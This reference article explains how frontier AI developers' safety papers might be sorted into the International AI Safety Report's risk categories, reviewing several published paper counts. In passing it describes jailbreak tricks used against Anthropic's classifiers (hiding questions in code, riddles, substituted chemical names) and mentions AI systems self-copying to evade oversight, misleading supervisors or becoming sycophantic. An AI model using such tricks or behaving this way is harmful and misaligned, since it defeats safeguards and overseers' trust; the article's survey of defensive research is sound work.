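# Sorting AI developers' safety work by the International AI Safety Report's risk categories

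## What are the report's three risk categories, and what do they cover?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what the most capable general-purpose AI systems can do, what harm could follow, and how well the known ways of reducing that harm work. General-purpose AI means models and systems, such as ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed in November 2023 to support the review. The UK Government commissioned it, and according to the report's Office of the Chair, its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. He and the other writers have full discretion over the content. They write for policymakers but recommend no particular policy.

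The report has had three editions so far. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026 with more than 100.

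An international panel advises on each edition. For 2026, its members came from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States, where most of the leading models come from, nominated a member for the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all commented on the 2026 edition as reviewers. Several of these are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. A tally by risk category would try to count the safety work of such companies.

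### The three categories

All three editions divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use, which the 2026 edition also calls misuse, covers harm that someone intentionally uses AI to cause. Fraud with cloned voices is a well-documented case. A scammer uses a voice generator, which is working as designed, to imitate an executive or relative and persuade the victim to send money. Bengio and colleagues cite incidents in which company executives authorised transfers of millions.

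A malfunction occurs when an AI system fails to operate as its developer or user intends and causes unintended harm. For example, a chatbot might give someone medical or legal advice that contains falsehoods. This category also includes loss of control, a far larger and more speculative risk in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

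Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The labour market is the standard example. In the early evidence, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. These risks can arise without malicious use or malfunction. For example, a firm might buy a writing tool that works as intended, then hire one fewer junior writer. Any harm appears only when thousands of firms do the same.

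The three definitions use different criteria. Malicious use depends on what a person intended, a malfunction on whether the system did what its makers or users intended, and a systemic risk on how widely people have adopted the technology. One harm can therefore meet more than one definition, and Bengio and colleagues describe the categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

The 2025 edition lists privacy as a systemic risk, but some of the mechanisms it describes seem to fit the other two categories. A model that accidentally leaks personal information from its training data looks like a malfunction by the report's own definitions, and a criminal who uses AI to infer sensitive facts about particular people looks like malicious use. The 2026 edition puts manipulation under malicious use, but its section on manipulation also covers companion apps (chatbots that simulate a personal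 relationship) that developers optimised for engagement and that can foster dependence even if nobody set out to manipulate users.

This is tolerable in a report on risks, since a reader loses little if a topic appears in one chapter with a pointer to another. It is a bigger problem when counting items, because each one has to go in a category, ideally only one.

### What each edition lists

The category names have stayed the same across editions, but the risks under them have changed. The table shows each edition's section titles, slightly shortened, with corresponding entries side by side. A dash means the edition has no section for that risk.

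| Category | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
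| Malicious use | Dual-use science | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | – |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | Labour market | Labour market impacts |
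| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI research and development divide | – |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | – |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | – |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | – |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | – |
| Systemic risks | – | – | Human autonomy |

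"Single points of failure" refers to the danger that many hospitals or banks will depend on the same few AI systems, so that one bug disrupts them all at once. The "divide" is the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China, partly because other countries lack the computing power. Human autonomy, the only new entry, is people's capacity to form and act on their own beliefs and goals. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust a system's output without checking it.

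The first two editions list thirteen risks each, and the third lists eight. The third keeps all four kinds of malicious use, so their share of the list rose from under a third to half. Based on page numbers in the contents lists, malicious use also grew from about 30% of the pages on the three categories in January 2025 to about 51% in February 2026. Systemic risks fell from about 45% to about 24%, and malfunctions stayed near a quarter. Page counts are a crude measure, and they reflect the writers' choice of scope rather than the size of any risk.

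Some rows also changed meaning while keeping their place. For the interim edition, Bengio described product functionality mostly as a problem of users misunderstanding what a product can do, for instance because of misleading advertising. By 2026 the corresponding section was about systems that fabricate information, write flawed code or, when working as agents that carry out tasks with little human oversight, fail before a person can step in. A paper on reducing fabricated answers would clearly fit the 2026 description but only awkwardly fit the interim one.

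### Why the 2026 list is shorter

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope, after what Bengio's foreword calls extensive consultation, to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It gives two reasons. First, policymakers most need a careful review where the science is thinnest, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Second, other bodies assess the wider social effects of AI, and the report names the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in particular.

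A footnote lists issues that the 2025 edition also addressed, such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It leaves out the global research divide and market concentration, which also lost their sections.

A year before the cut, Bengio had counted biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established, and had said that no combination of techniques could fully resolve them. The cut should therefore not be read as a finding that the dropped problems had been solved or had turned out to be minor. The focus on "emerging" risks does not fully explain it either, because scams and non-consensual sexual imagery were on the same list of established harms and stayed in the 2026 report. The difference seems to be partly one of emphasis. The report cites the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley, which singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity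 as risks at the frontier and mentioned fairness and privacy among the broader impacts.

The UN panel has since taken up some of the topics that were dropped. The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The findings fall under seven domains. One includes environmental implications and another covers human rights, information and democracy, but no domain title mentions bias, privacy or copyright. The domains also cover the uses of AI in health and education, so they can't readily serve as a list of risks.

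Anyone who counts safety work therefore has to say which edition's list they are using. The 2026 list has no named risk for papers on bias, and it has only two for research on society-wide effects, down from six.

### "Systemic risk" in European law

The third category, systemic risks, shares its name with a legal term that means something else. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

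The EU AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" to particular models. Article 51 classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model that it considers to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

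In the safety report's glossary, by contrast, systemic risks come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". On this point the two definitions are nearly opposite. For example, Bengio and colleagues put the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon under malicious use. In European law it would very likely be a systemic risk, because the EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, which explains the term, includes major accidents and serious consequences for public health and safety. Falling demand for junior writers is a systemic risk in the safety report, but it would count as one under the law only through some broader phrase such as "economic security".

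A company document written with the European law in mind may use "systemic risk" to refer to weapons and accidents, so counting by label could put work in the wrong category. Whoever sorts such documents has to go by what the work is about.

### From sorting risks to sorting work

What developers do about these risks usually goes by the name of a technique. Five kinds of work come up again and again:

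- Alignment research tries to make AI systems use their capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.
- Training on human feedback (in full, reinforcement learning from human feedback) refines a model by using people's ratings of its answers as the reward signal.
- Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model and why it produced a particular output.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as break into computer systems or develop a pathogen.
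- Misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from getting harmful help out of a system, for instance filters that block certain outputs or rules that limit access to vetted users.

Only some of these names indicate a risk category. Misuse safeguards belong to malicious use almost by definition, but "interpretability" refers to how researchers study a model, whichever harm they hope to prevent.

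The 2026 report organizes its main chapter on risk management largely by method, with testing and incident reporting in one section and technical safeguards and monitoring in another, although its section on AI-generated content also covers countermeasures to that one risk, such as watermarks. The interim edition had a separate heading, beside the three categories, for "cross-cutting risk factors", meaning features of general-purpose AI that raise the likelihood or severity of several risks at once. Among the technical factors were the difficulty of ensuring that systems reliably behave as intended and the poor understanding of their inner workings. Alignment and interpretability researchers work on roughly these problems, so the interim edition already placed the causes of risk that much of today's safety research addresses outside its three categories.

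The report's categories are meant to describe how harm comes about, and for that purpose it matters little that they overlap or change in scope. A tally of safety work would instead use them to assign each paper a frontier developer publishes, or each member of its safety staff, to malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks. Whether the categories are suited to this depends on how often the work is tied to a particular harm, and on whether two people who read the same paper would name the same harm.

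## How have developers' safety papers been counted so far?

No published count seems to sort developers' safety papers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Researchers have instead sorted them by technique or field, or have only separated safety papers from other papers. Three of these counts focus on frontier developers, with data ending in July 2024, in March 2025 and during 2025.

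No one seems to have counted everything developers published on safety in 2026 yet. Tallies of conference papers track the research field as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, and a few other tallies extend into 2026.

### Papers on large-scale risks

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

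Delaney and colleagues searched the three companies' websites by hand. They also used a program to search a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They included a paper if it was relevant to building AI systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". They judged this from the title and abstract, and read further when unsure.

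To sort the papers, they drew up a list of eleven approaches from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. They put each paper under only the approach that fitted it best, even if others also fitted. They used a language model to check their choices and changed some as a result.

| Approach | What the researchers try to do | First version | Corrected version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
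| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the output | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 17 | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model well behaved on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities, or for a tendency to use them | 7 | 9 |
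| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a system's tendency to gather power and resources | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design | Develop alternatives to current AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with bad traits, such as deceptiveness, in order to study them | 1 | 1 |
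| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Prevent harm from a model even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 61 | 80 |

Both versions date from September 2024. The correction added 19 papers, which raised the total by almost a third but barely changed the pattern. Human feedback and interpretability make up a little over 60% of the papers in both versions. The clearest change is in unlearning, where the first version found no papers from the companies.

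The old numbers are still around. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although the corrected count has 19. The publisher's own page, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gave a total of 61 in September 2025. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

A company with a zero in the table may still have worked on the topic. Google DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate with one another, and had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Delaney and colleagues mention both, but the relevant papers fell outside their search because some had a first author who worked elsewhere and some had titles without any of the keywords.

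They deliberately excluded technical AI governance, such as ways of making a dangerous model harder to steal, and measures to reduce the risks of systems already in use. They also excluded "systemic AI safety", which means reducing risk by changing the context in which AI systems operate.

Systemic AI safety differs from work on the International AI Safety Report's systemic risks, despite the similar name. One of Delaney and colleagues' examples is using AI to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, which would count as a response to malicious use under the report's categories. Research on falling demand for junior workers would not have qualified, since it concerns neither misuse nor accidents. Anyone who re-sorts the 80 papers by the report's risk categories should therefore expect to find almost nothing under systemic risks, however much work the companies were doing on them.

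The restriction to large-scale risks can also divide work that uses a single technique. Unlearning, for example, first attracted interest as a way to protect privacy, because European law gives people a right to have their data erased. Delaney and colleagues counted papers on using it to remove knowledge useful for weapons, but not AI companies' papers on using it to remove data about individuals.

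### Papers on safety and reliability

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much wider definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They included technical and policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or makes models more reliable, at any point before or after release. They belong to the AI Disclosures Project and also argue in the paper that outside researchers should get access to data on how AI systems behave in use.

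Their sample runs from January 2020 to March 2025 and covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, of which 383 were corporate and 795 academic.

Most of the papers come from OpenAlex, an open database of research. It has no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications from the companies' websites and added Delaney and colleagues' list. They say their results broadly confirm the earlier count. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both counts include some of the same papers from those companies.

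Strauss and colleagues first used a keyword search to keep every paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "control", "testing" or "trust", which was about half of them. They then used a language model to check whether each remaining paper was about safety and reliability, which removed around two thirds of those. They name the model as o3-mini in some places and as other small OpenAI models elsewhere, which would make the selection hard to repeat exactly.

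The language model also put each paper into exactly one of eight sub-categories, using the title and abstract, and gave a reason for its choice:

- Testing and evaluation: measuring what models can do, and their risks and flaws.
- Alignment: only work done before release, including research on deception and power-seeking.
- Interpretability and transparency: explaining how models reach their outputs.
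- Ethics and bias: finding and reducing unfair treatment, especially of marginalised groups.
- Privacy and security: protecting systems against attack and misuse, and people against privacy violations.
- Multi-agent and agentic safety: problems specific to AI agents and to their interactions.
- Policy and governance: laws, standards and institutions.
- Post-deployment risks and model traits: effects of products on the market, including addictiveness and persuasion, and some kinds of misuse for profit.

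Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship for much of their analysis. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the paper counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduces the 383 corporate safety papers to 255.

The choice of rule can greatly change how much credit a developer gets for an individual paper. Suppose a university researcher is the first author of a paper with nine co-authors from OpenAI. Under fractional authorship, OpenAI gets credit for 0.9 of a paper. Under the rule that Delaney and colleagues used, OpenAI gets no credit unless the paper is on its website, because the first author works elsewhere.

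After this adjustment, the five companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI, of which about one in six concerned safety and reliability. For the universities, the share was about one in eight. One table gives lower figures for "all" generative AI papers, but the numbers add up only if that row leaves out the safety papers.

Most of the 1,527 corporate papers come from Google and Microsoft. Google, including Google DeepMind, accounts for 969 and Microsoft for 369. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have between 62 and 64 each, though Meta's count may be too low because nobody collected papers from its website.

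### What the corporate papers were about

Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety research was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, both of which had grown markedly. Throughout the period, companies did little research on policy and governance or on post-deployment risks, and very little on the safety of agents.

They interpret this as a focus on models in the laboratory and a neglect of products in use. The categories only partly support that reading, because their scheme defines alignment as pre-deployment work but allows testing to include systems in use. When they used two language models to review the testing papers, roughly 15% to 35% dealt substantially with systems in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

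They say in summary that bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers", but their data don't support a claim that strong. Their chart omits the number of papers for any category with fewer than ten, so a category without a number may still contain some. Elsewhere they say only that bias is far more prominent in academic work. They also suggest that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's "personality", to be dealt with before release. A classifier that has to pick one category might well put a paper that takes this approach under alignment.

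The 4% figure is the most likely to be misquoted. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, separately from the eight sub-categories. They found 67 corporate papers after adjusting for authorship. Of these, 24 were about accuracy, including fabricated answers and coding errors. Nine were about medicine, nine about finance, eight about misinformation, and two about copyright. Six were about behavioural topics, such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), but none of those six dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots.

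Those 67 papers are 4% of all 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI, including those that aren't about safety. If all 67 were safety papers, they would be 26% of the 255 corporate safety papers. Many are not, since only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones in the same table count as safety research. These topics therefore make up less than 26% of corporate safety papers, but the published totals don't show how much less.

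The keywords are also narrow. The medical search used "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper on diagnosing patients that contained none of those terms. The 4% is probably an underestimate, but so is the universities' 6%, which comes from the same search.

Citations give a different picture from paper counts. The companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. But a few heavily cited papers can dominate an average. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to lack an OpenAI paper on human feedback with 13,000 citations, more than a tenth of the total they recorded for all five companies.

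### Judging by title alone

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) made a simpler estimate of what share of three companies' published output is about safety at all. The count, published in January 2026, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke had a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities (what AI systems can do) or something else. Finke then rounded the safety estimate to a yes or a no, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety items changed over time.

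The share devoted to safety rose for OpenAI and, slightly, for Google DeepMind. It fell for Anthropic, which surprised Finke because Anthropic is known as the safety-minded company. Finke gives the shares only in charts. The trends may partly reflect what each company chose to put on its blog. Anthropic, for instance, may simply have begun to write more about its products.

Readers of a cross-post of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the program had not searched, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbot models, which lowers its safety share. Finke accepted that the count needed a second version. The cross-post says that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Ranking the three companies by this count would be unwise.

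A paper's title can also be misleading. The OpenAI research on human feedback that is missing from the citation figures has two versions, an earlier one called "Aligning language models to follow instructions" and a later one called "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback". Someone who saw only the titles would probably call the first safety research and might well call the second capabilities research.

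Finke recommends the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, as a much better measure. For the edition described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Such grades may be a better guide to how seriously a company takes safety, but they don't measure how much of its work goes into each risk, such as fraud or loss of control.

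### How the definition moves the total

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own definition of AI safety research because it found "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out".

The biggest choice is whether to include AI ethics, the field where most research on bias and fairness takes place. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compared 6,442 papers from both fields with lists of safety and ethics keywords. About 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms and 9.5% both. A count of safety papers would therefore be 2,874 if it included only those that matched safety terms alone, 3,483 if it added those that matched both, and 6,442 if it also included ethics.

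These papers come from the whole research community, and the proportions at frontier developers may be quite different. But the counts of developers' papers differ in the same choice. Research on bias in a hiring tool would clearly fit Strauss and colleagues' definition and probably fall outside Delaney and colleagues' definition. Whether Finke's count included it would depend on how a language model interpreted the title.

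A stricter definition of safety research could also shrink the totals. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. If they had excluded papers on human feedback as ordinary product development, their total would have dropped from 80 to 49.

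The gap between 80 papers and 383 is only partly due to definitions. Strauss and colleagues also covered two more companies and a period twice as long, and they counted papers on which a company's researchers were only co-authors.

### What papers don't show

All of these counts depend on what companies choose to publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons a company might not publish its safety research. Publishing it may help competitors, since some of it also makes models more capable. It may also help foreign governments, or people who want to bypass a safeguard. And writing a paper takes time that researchers may prefer to spend on something else.

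These reasons apply more to some topics than others. Research on interpretability is fairly harmless to publish, whereas a paper on how to defend a model against hostile users may help those users. Delaney and colleagues therefore suspect that paper counts understate companies' work on robustness. If so, a tally by risk category would probably undercount work on malicious use in particular, because secrecy is most useful there.

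Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that the institutions in their sample published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. A fall in safety papers could therefore mean less safety research or just less publishing. One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* also pointed out that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable. This means safety's share of published papers may be much higher than its share of the work.

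Papers are also an uneven measure of work, because a short note by one person and a year's work by a large team each count as one. Fractional authorship divides the credit for a paper between institutions, but every paper still has the same total weight.

Developers also publish some safety work in forms other than papers. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card or technical report describing the model and the tests they ran on it. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their count. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched system cards and technical reports from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on a range of safety topics. The documents covered seven series of models from American and Chinese companies.

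Discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern in these documents from the start, and cybersecurity and weapons had received more attention over the last two years. This complicates the finding that companies have lost interest in bias. They may now write few papers about it but still test for it before each release. The evidence is thin, however, because Chalkidis and Søgaard counted a topic as considered if developers discussed it, tested for it or said they meant to reduce it, whether or not they did anything effective.

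Product safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, are even harder to see in publications. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole database, which also covered universities. A company could employ a large team to catch fraudsters who use its chatbot without that team's work ever appearing in a count of papers.

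## What happens when an existing count is sorted into the three categories?

The count by Delaney and colleagues is the easiest to re-sort, because misuse and accidents roughly match the International AI Safety Report's malicious use and malfunctions. Even so, malfunctions could account for anywhere from 11% to 98% of its 80 papers, and malicious use for anywhere from 3% to 89%.

### Sorting the 80 papers

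The table puts each approach under a category. These assignments are this reference's own, and Delaney and colleagues might disagree with any of them.

| Approach | Papers | Category | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Malfunction | The danger is a system that gathers power nobody meant it to have |
| Honest AI | 3 | Malfunction | A system that misreports what it has learned is failing its users |
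| Safety by design | 2 | Malfunction | The aim is a system that people have stronger reasons to expect to behave as intended |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Malfunction | Researchers build in traits such as deceptiveness to learn how unintended behaviour works |
| Unlearning | 2 | Malicious use | Developers remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon |
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Either | Feedback can teach a model to do what users intend and to refuse harmful requests |
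| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Either | It could expose a model's unintended goals or its dangerous abilities |
| Robustness | 10 | Either | It covers both unfamiliar situations and deliberate attacks |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Either | They test for abilities that would help a criminal and for ones that would help a model escape oversight |

The other two approaches, multi-agent safety and controlling untrusted AIs, had no papers. So nine papers are clearly about malfunctions, two are clearly about malicious use, and 69 could be about either.

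Robustness is the clearest case of an open approach, because it covers research on both malfunctions and malicious use. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that learned from stop signs of one colour or shape and might not stop at a different one, which would be a malfunction. They also say that more robust chatbots could make it harder for users to get information about designing bioweapons, which would reduce malicious use.

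Some safety evaluations test whether a model could design a biological weapon. Others test whether it could copy itself onto a new server, which might help it evade human oversight.

The 31 papers on human feedback matter most because there are so many. Much of this research is about what to do when people can't easily judge a system's output. In one method, called debate, two copies of an AI system argue and criticise each other's reasoning, and a person decides which is right. The risk here is that a system might mislead the people supervising it, which is a malfunction. But developers also use feedback to teach chatbots to refuse requests, and Delaney and colleagues note that this can make chatbots less likely to give advice on committing crimes.

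### How wide the range is

If *x* of the 69 open papers belong under malfunctions, that category has 9 + *x* papers and malicious use has 2 + (69 − *x*). The totals are 9 and 71 if *x* is 0, and 78 and 2 if *x* is 69. These bounds are this reference's arithmetic, not a finding by Delaney and colleagues.

An even split of the open papers would give 43.5 papers on malfunctions and 36.5 on malicious use, or 54% and 46%, but nobody has shown that half of the interpretability papers are about misuse. Nothing in the count makes the middle of the range more likely than the ends, so the bounds aren't a margin of error around the even split.

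Systemic risks get zero papers whatever the value of *x*, because the search excluded them. The approach closest to a systemic risk is multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from the interaction of many AI systems. Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. No single algorithm needed to malfunction for that to happen. But the count includes no papers on multi-agent safety, so classifying it as a systemic risk would still leave the total at zero.

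### If a reader disputes an assignment

A reader could challenge several of the assignments. Here is how changing some of them, one row at a time, would affect the range.

| Change | Malfunctions | Malicious use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9–78 (11%–98%) | 2–71 (3%–89%) |
| Unlearning could be either | 9–80 (11%–100%) | 0–71 (0%–89%) |
| Safety by design could be either | 7–78 (9%–98%) | 2–73 (3%–91%) |
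| Robustness is about malicious use | 9–68 (11%–85%) | 12–71 (15%–89%) |
| Human feedback is about malfunctions | 40–78 (50%–98%) | 2–40 (3%–50%) |
| Human feedback and interpretability are both about malfunctions | 59–78 (74%–98%) | 2–21 (3%–26%) |

Delaney and colleagues themselves give a reason to move unlearning into the malfunctions category. They suggest that developers could use it to remove what a model knows about its own training and about how people oversee it, which would make it harder for a model that tended to seek power to form plans its supervisors wouldn't want. Only two papers would move, so the choice hardly affects the range.

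Counting all 31 human feedback papers as work on making systems behave as intended would put malfunctions at half of the total or more. This is defensible because most of the feedback methods that Delaney and colleagues describe deal with output that people struggle to evaluate, which is a problem even when every user is honest. Moving interpretability to malfunctions as well would raise the share to at least 74%.

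Some of the 31 papers may still be about malicious use. One of the methods under this heading is Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates outputs against a written set of principles, and Delaney and colleagues cite its effect on criminal advice as one of its benefits.

The weaker claim that most of the 80 papers concern malfunctions is easier to defend. It would be true if at least 32 of the 69 open papers belonged in that category, while malicious use would need 39 for a majority. Because much of the feedback research is about supervision, a majority for malfunctions seems more likely than not. But that is a judgement about what the papers probably contain, and the published totals can't confirm it.

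### Why the totals don't convert

The range is so wide because Delaney and colleagues sort research by technique, while the safety report's categories are based on harm. Counts by technique don't show how many papers address each harm, just as someone who knew how many medical papers used X-rays, blood tests or surgery couldn't work out how many were about cancer.

The 2026 edition of the safety report covers risks in chapter 2 and ways of managing them separately in chapter 3. Chapter 3 orders the technical safeguards by when someone applies them: while developing a model, while people are using it, or after its output has spread.

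Some of the descriptions in chapter 3 point to one kind of harm. For example, monitoring how users interact with a system helps developers find malicious users and cut them off. Other safeguards work against more than one kind. Bengio and colleagues say that content filters reduce both accidental harm and misuse. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to cope. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a way to make the model refuse to cause harm in unfamiliar contexts and resist malicious users.

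Human feedback is more complicated still, because it can cause malfunctions as well as prevent them. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers train a model too hard to win people's approval, it may become sycophantic or deceptive. A paper on improving human feedback might therefore be trying to fix a fault that earlier human feedback introduced.

Several techniques can also address the same harm. To prevent misuse, a developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests and also filter what users type and what the model produces. Bengio and colleagues recommend layering safeguards like this because each one has weaknesses. A study of misuse could therefore appear under almost any technique, so totals for techniques can't be converted into totals for harms without going back to the papers.

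### Papers that name a harm

Six papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, dated 2025 and 2026, illustrate how well this sorting works. They were chosen to cover different techniques, so their proportions across the categories can't be generalized to the developers' work as a whole. This reference again assigned the categories itself, based on each paper's abstract or introductory passages.

Three of the papers are about malicious use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes filters that detect and block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable content, generated artificial examples from it, and trained the filters on those. One filter checks what the user types and the other checks what the model writes. Because the constitution specifies the harm, developers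 can adapt the approach to new threats by changing the definitions, as the paper points out.

Attackers found ways around these filters. Some scattered a harmful question through computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responds with a filter that reads the model's answer together with the question. To save computing power, a lightweight check screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

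Cunningham and colleagues mention only jailbreaks in their abstract, though their purpose is clear. They explain in the introduction that they are particularly concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A person sorting by abstract would choose the right category but might not know which risk within it the paper addressed.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) study probes, a related defence, at Google DeepMind. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model produces internally while it processes a prompt. The model computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. The researchers trained theirs to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

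Probes that worked on short prompts tended to fail on long ones, where a small harmful passage can get lost among harmless text. One solution Kramár and colleagues tried was to base the probe's result on the highest-scoring pieces of text instead of an average. They also combined a probe with a language model, which handled only the cases where the probe's score was inconclusive. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and used the language model less than 10% of the time. Google DeepMind has since put misuse probes into Gemini, its main family of models, although the techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

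The paper by Kramár and colleagues lists "interpretability" among its keywords, so a count by technique could reasonably put it there. Going by technique could even lead someone to the wrong risk category, because Bengio and colleagues present the monitoring of a model's internal computations mainly as a way to detect deception, which would be a malfunction. But the paper's abstract opens with the need to stop "bad actors misusing increasingly powerful systems", which is enough to show that the paper is about malicious use.

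### Does the stated motivation settle it?

This suggests sorting each paper by the reason its researchers give for writing it, rather than by its technique. The rule works for all three papers on misuse and would probably settle the category of some of the 69 open papers too. It fails when researchers have two harms in mind, a long list of harms, or none.

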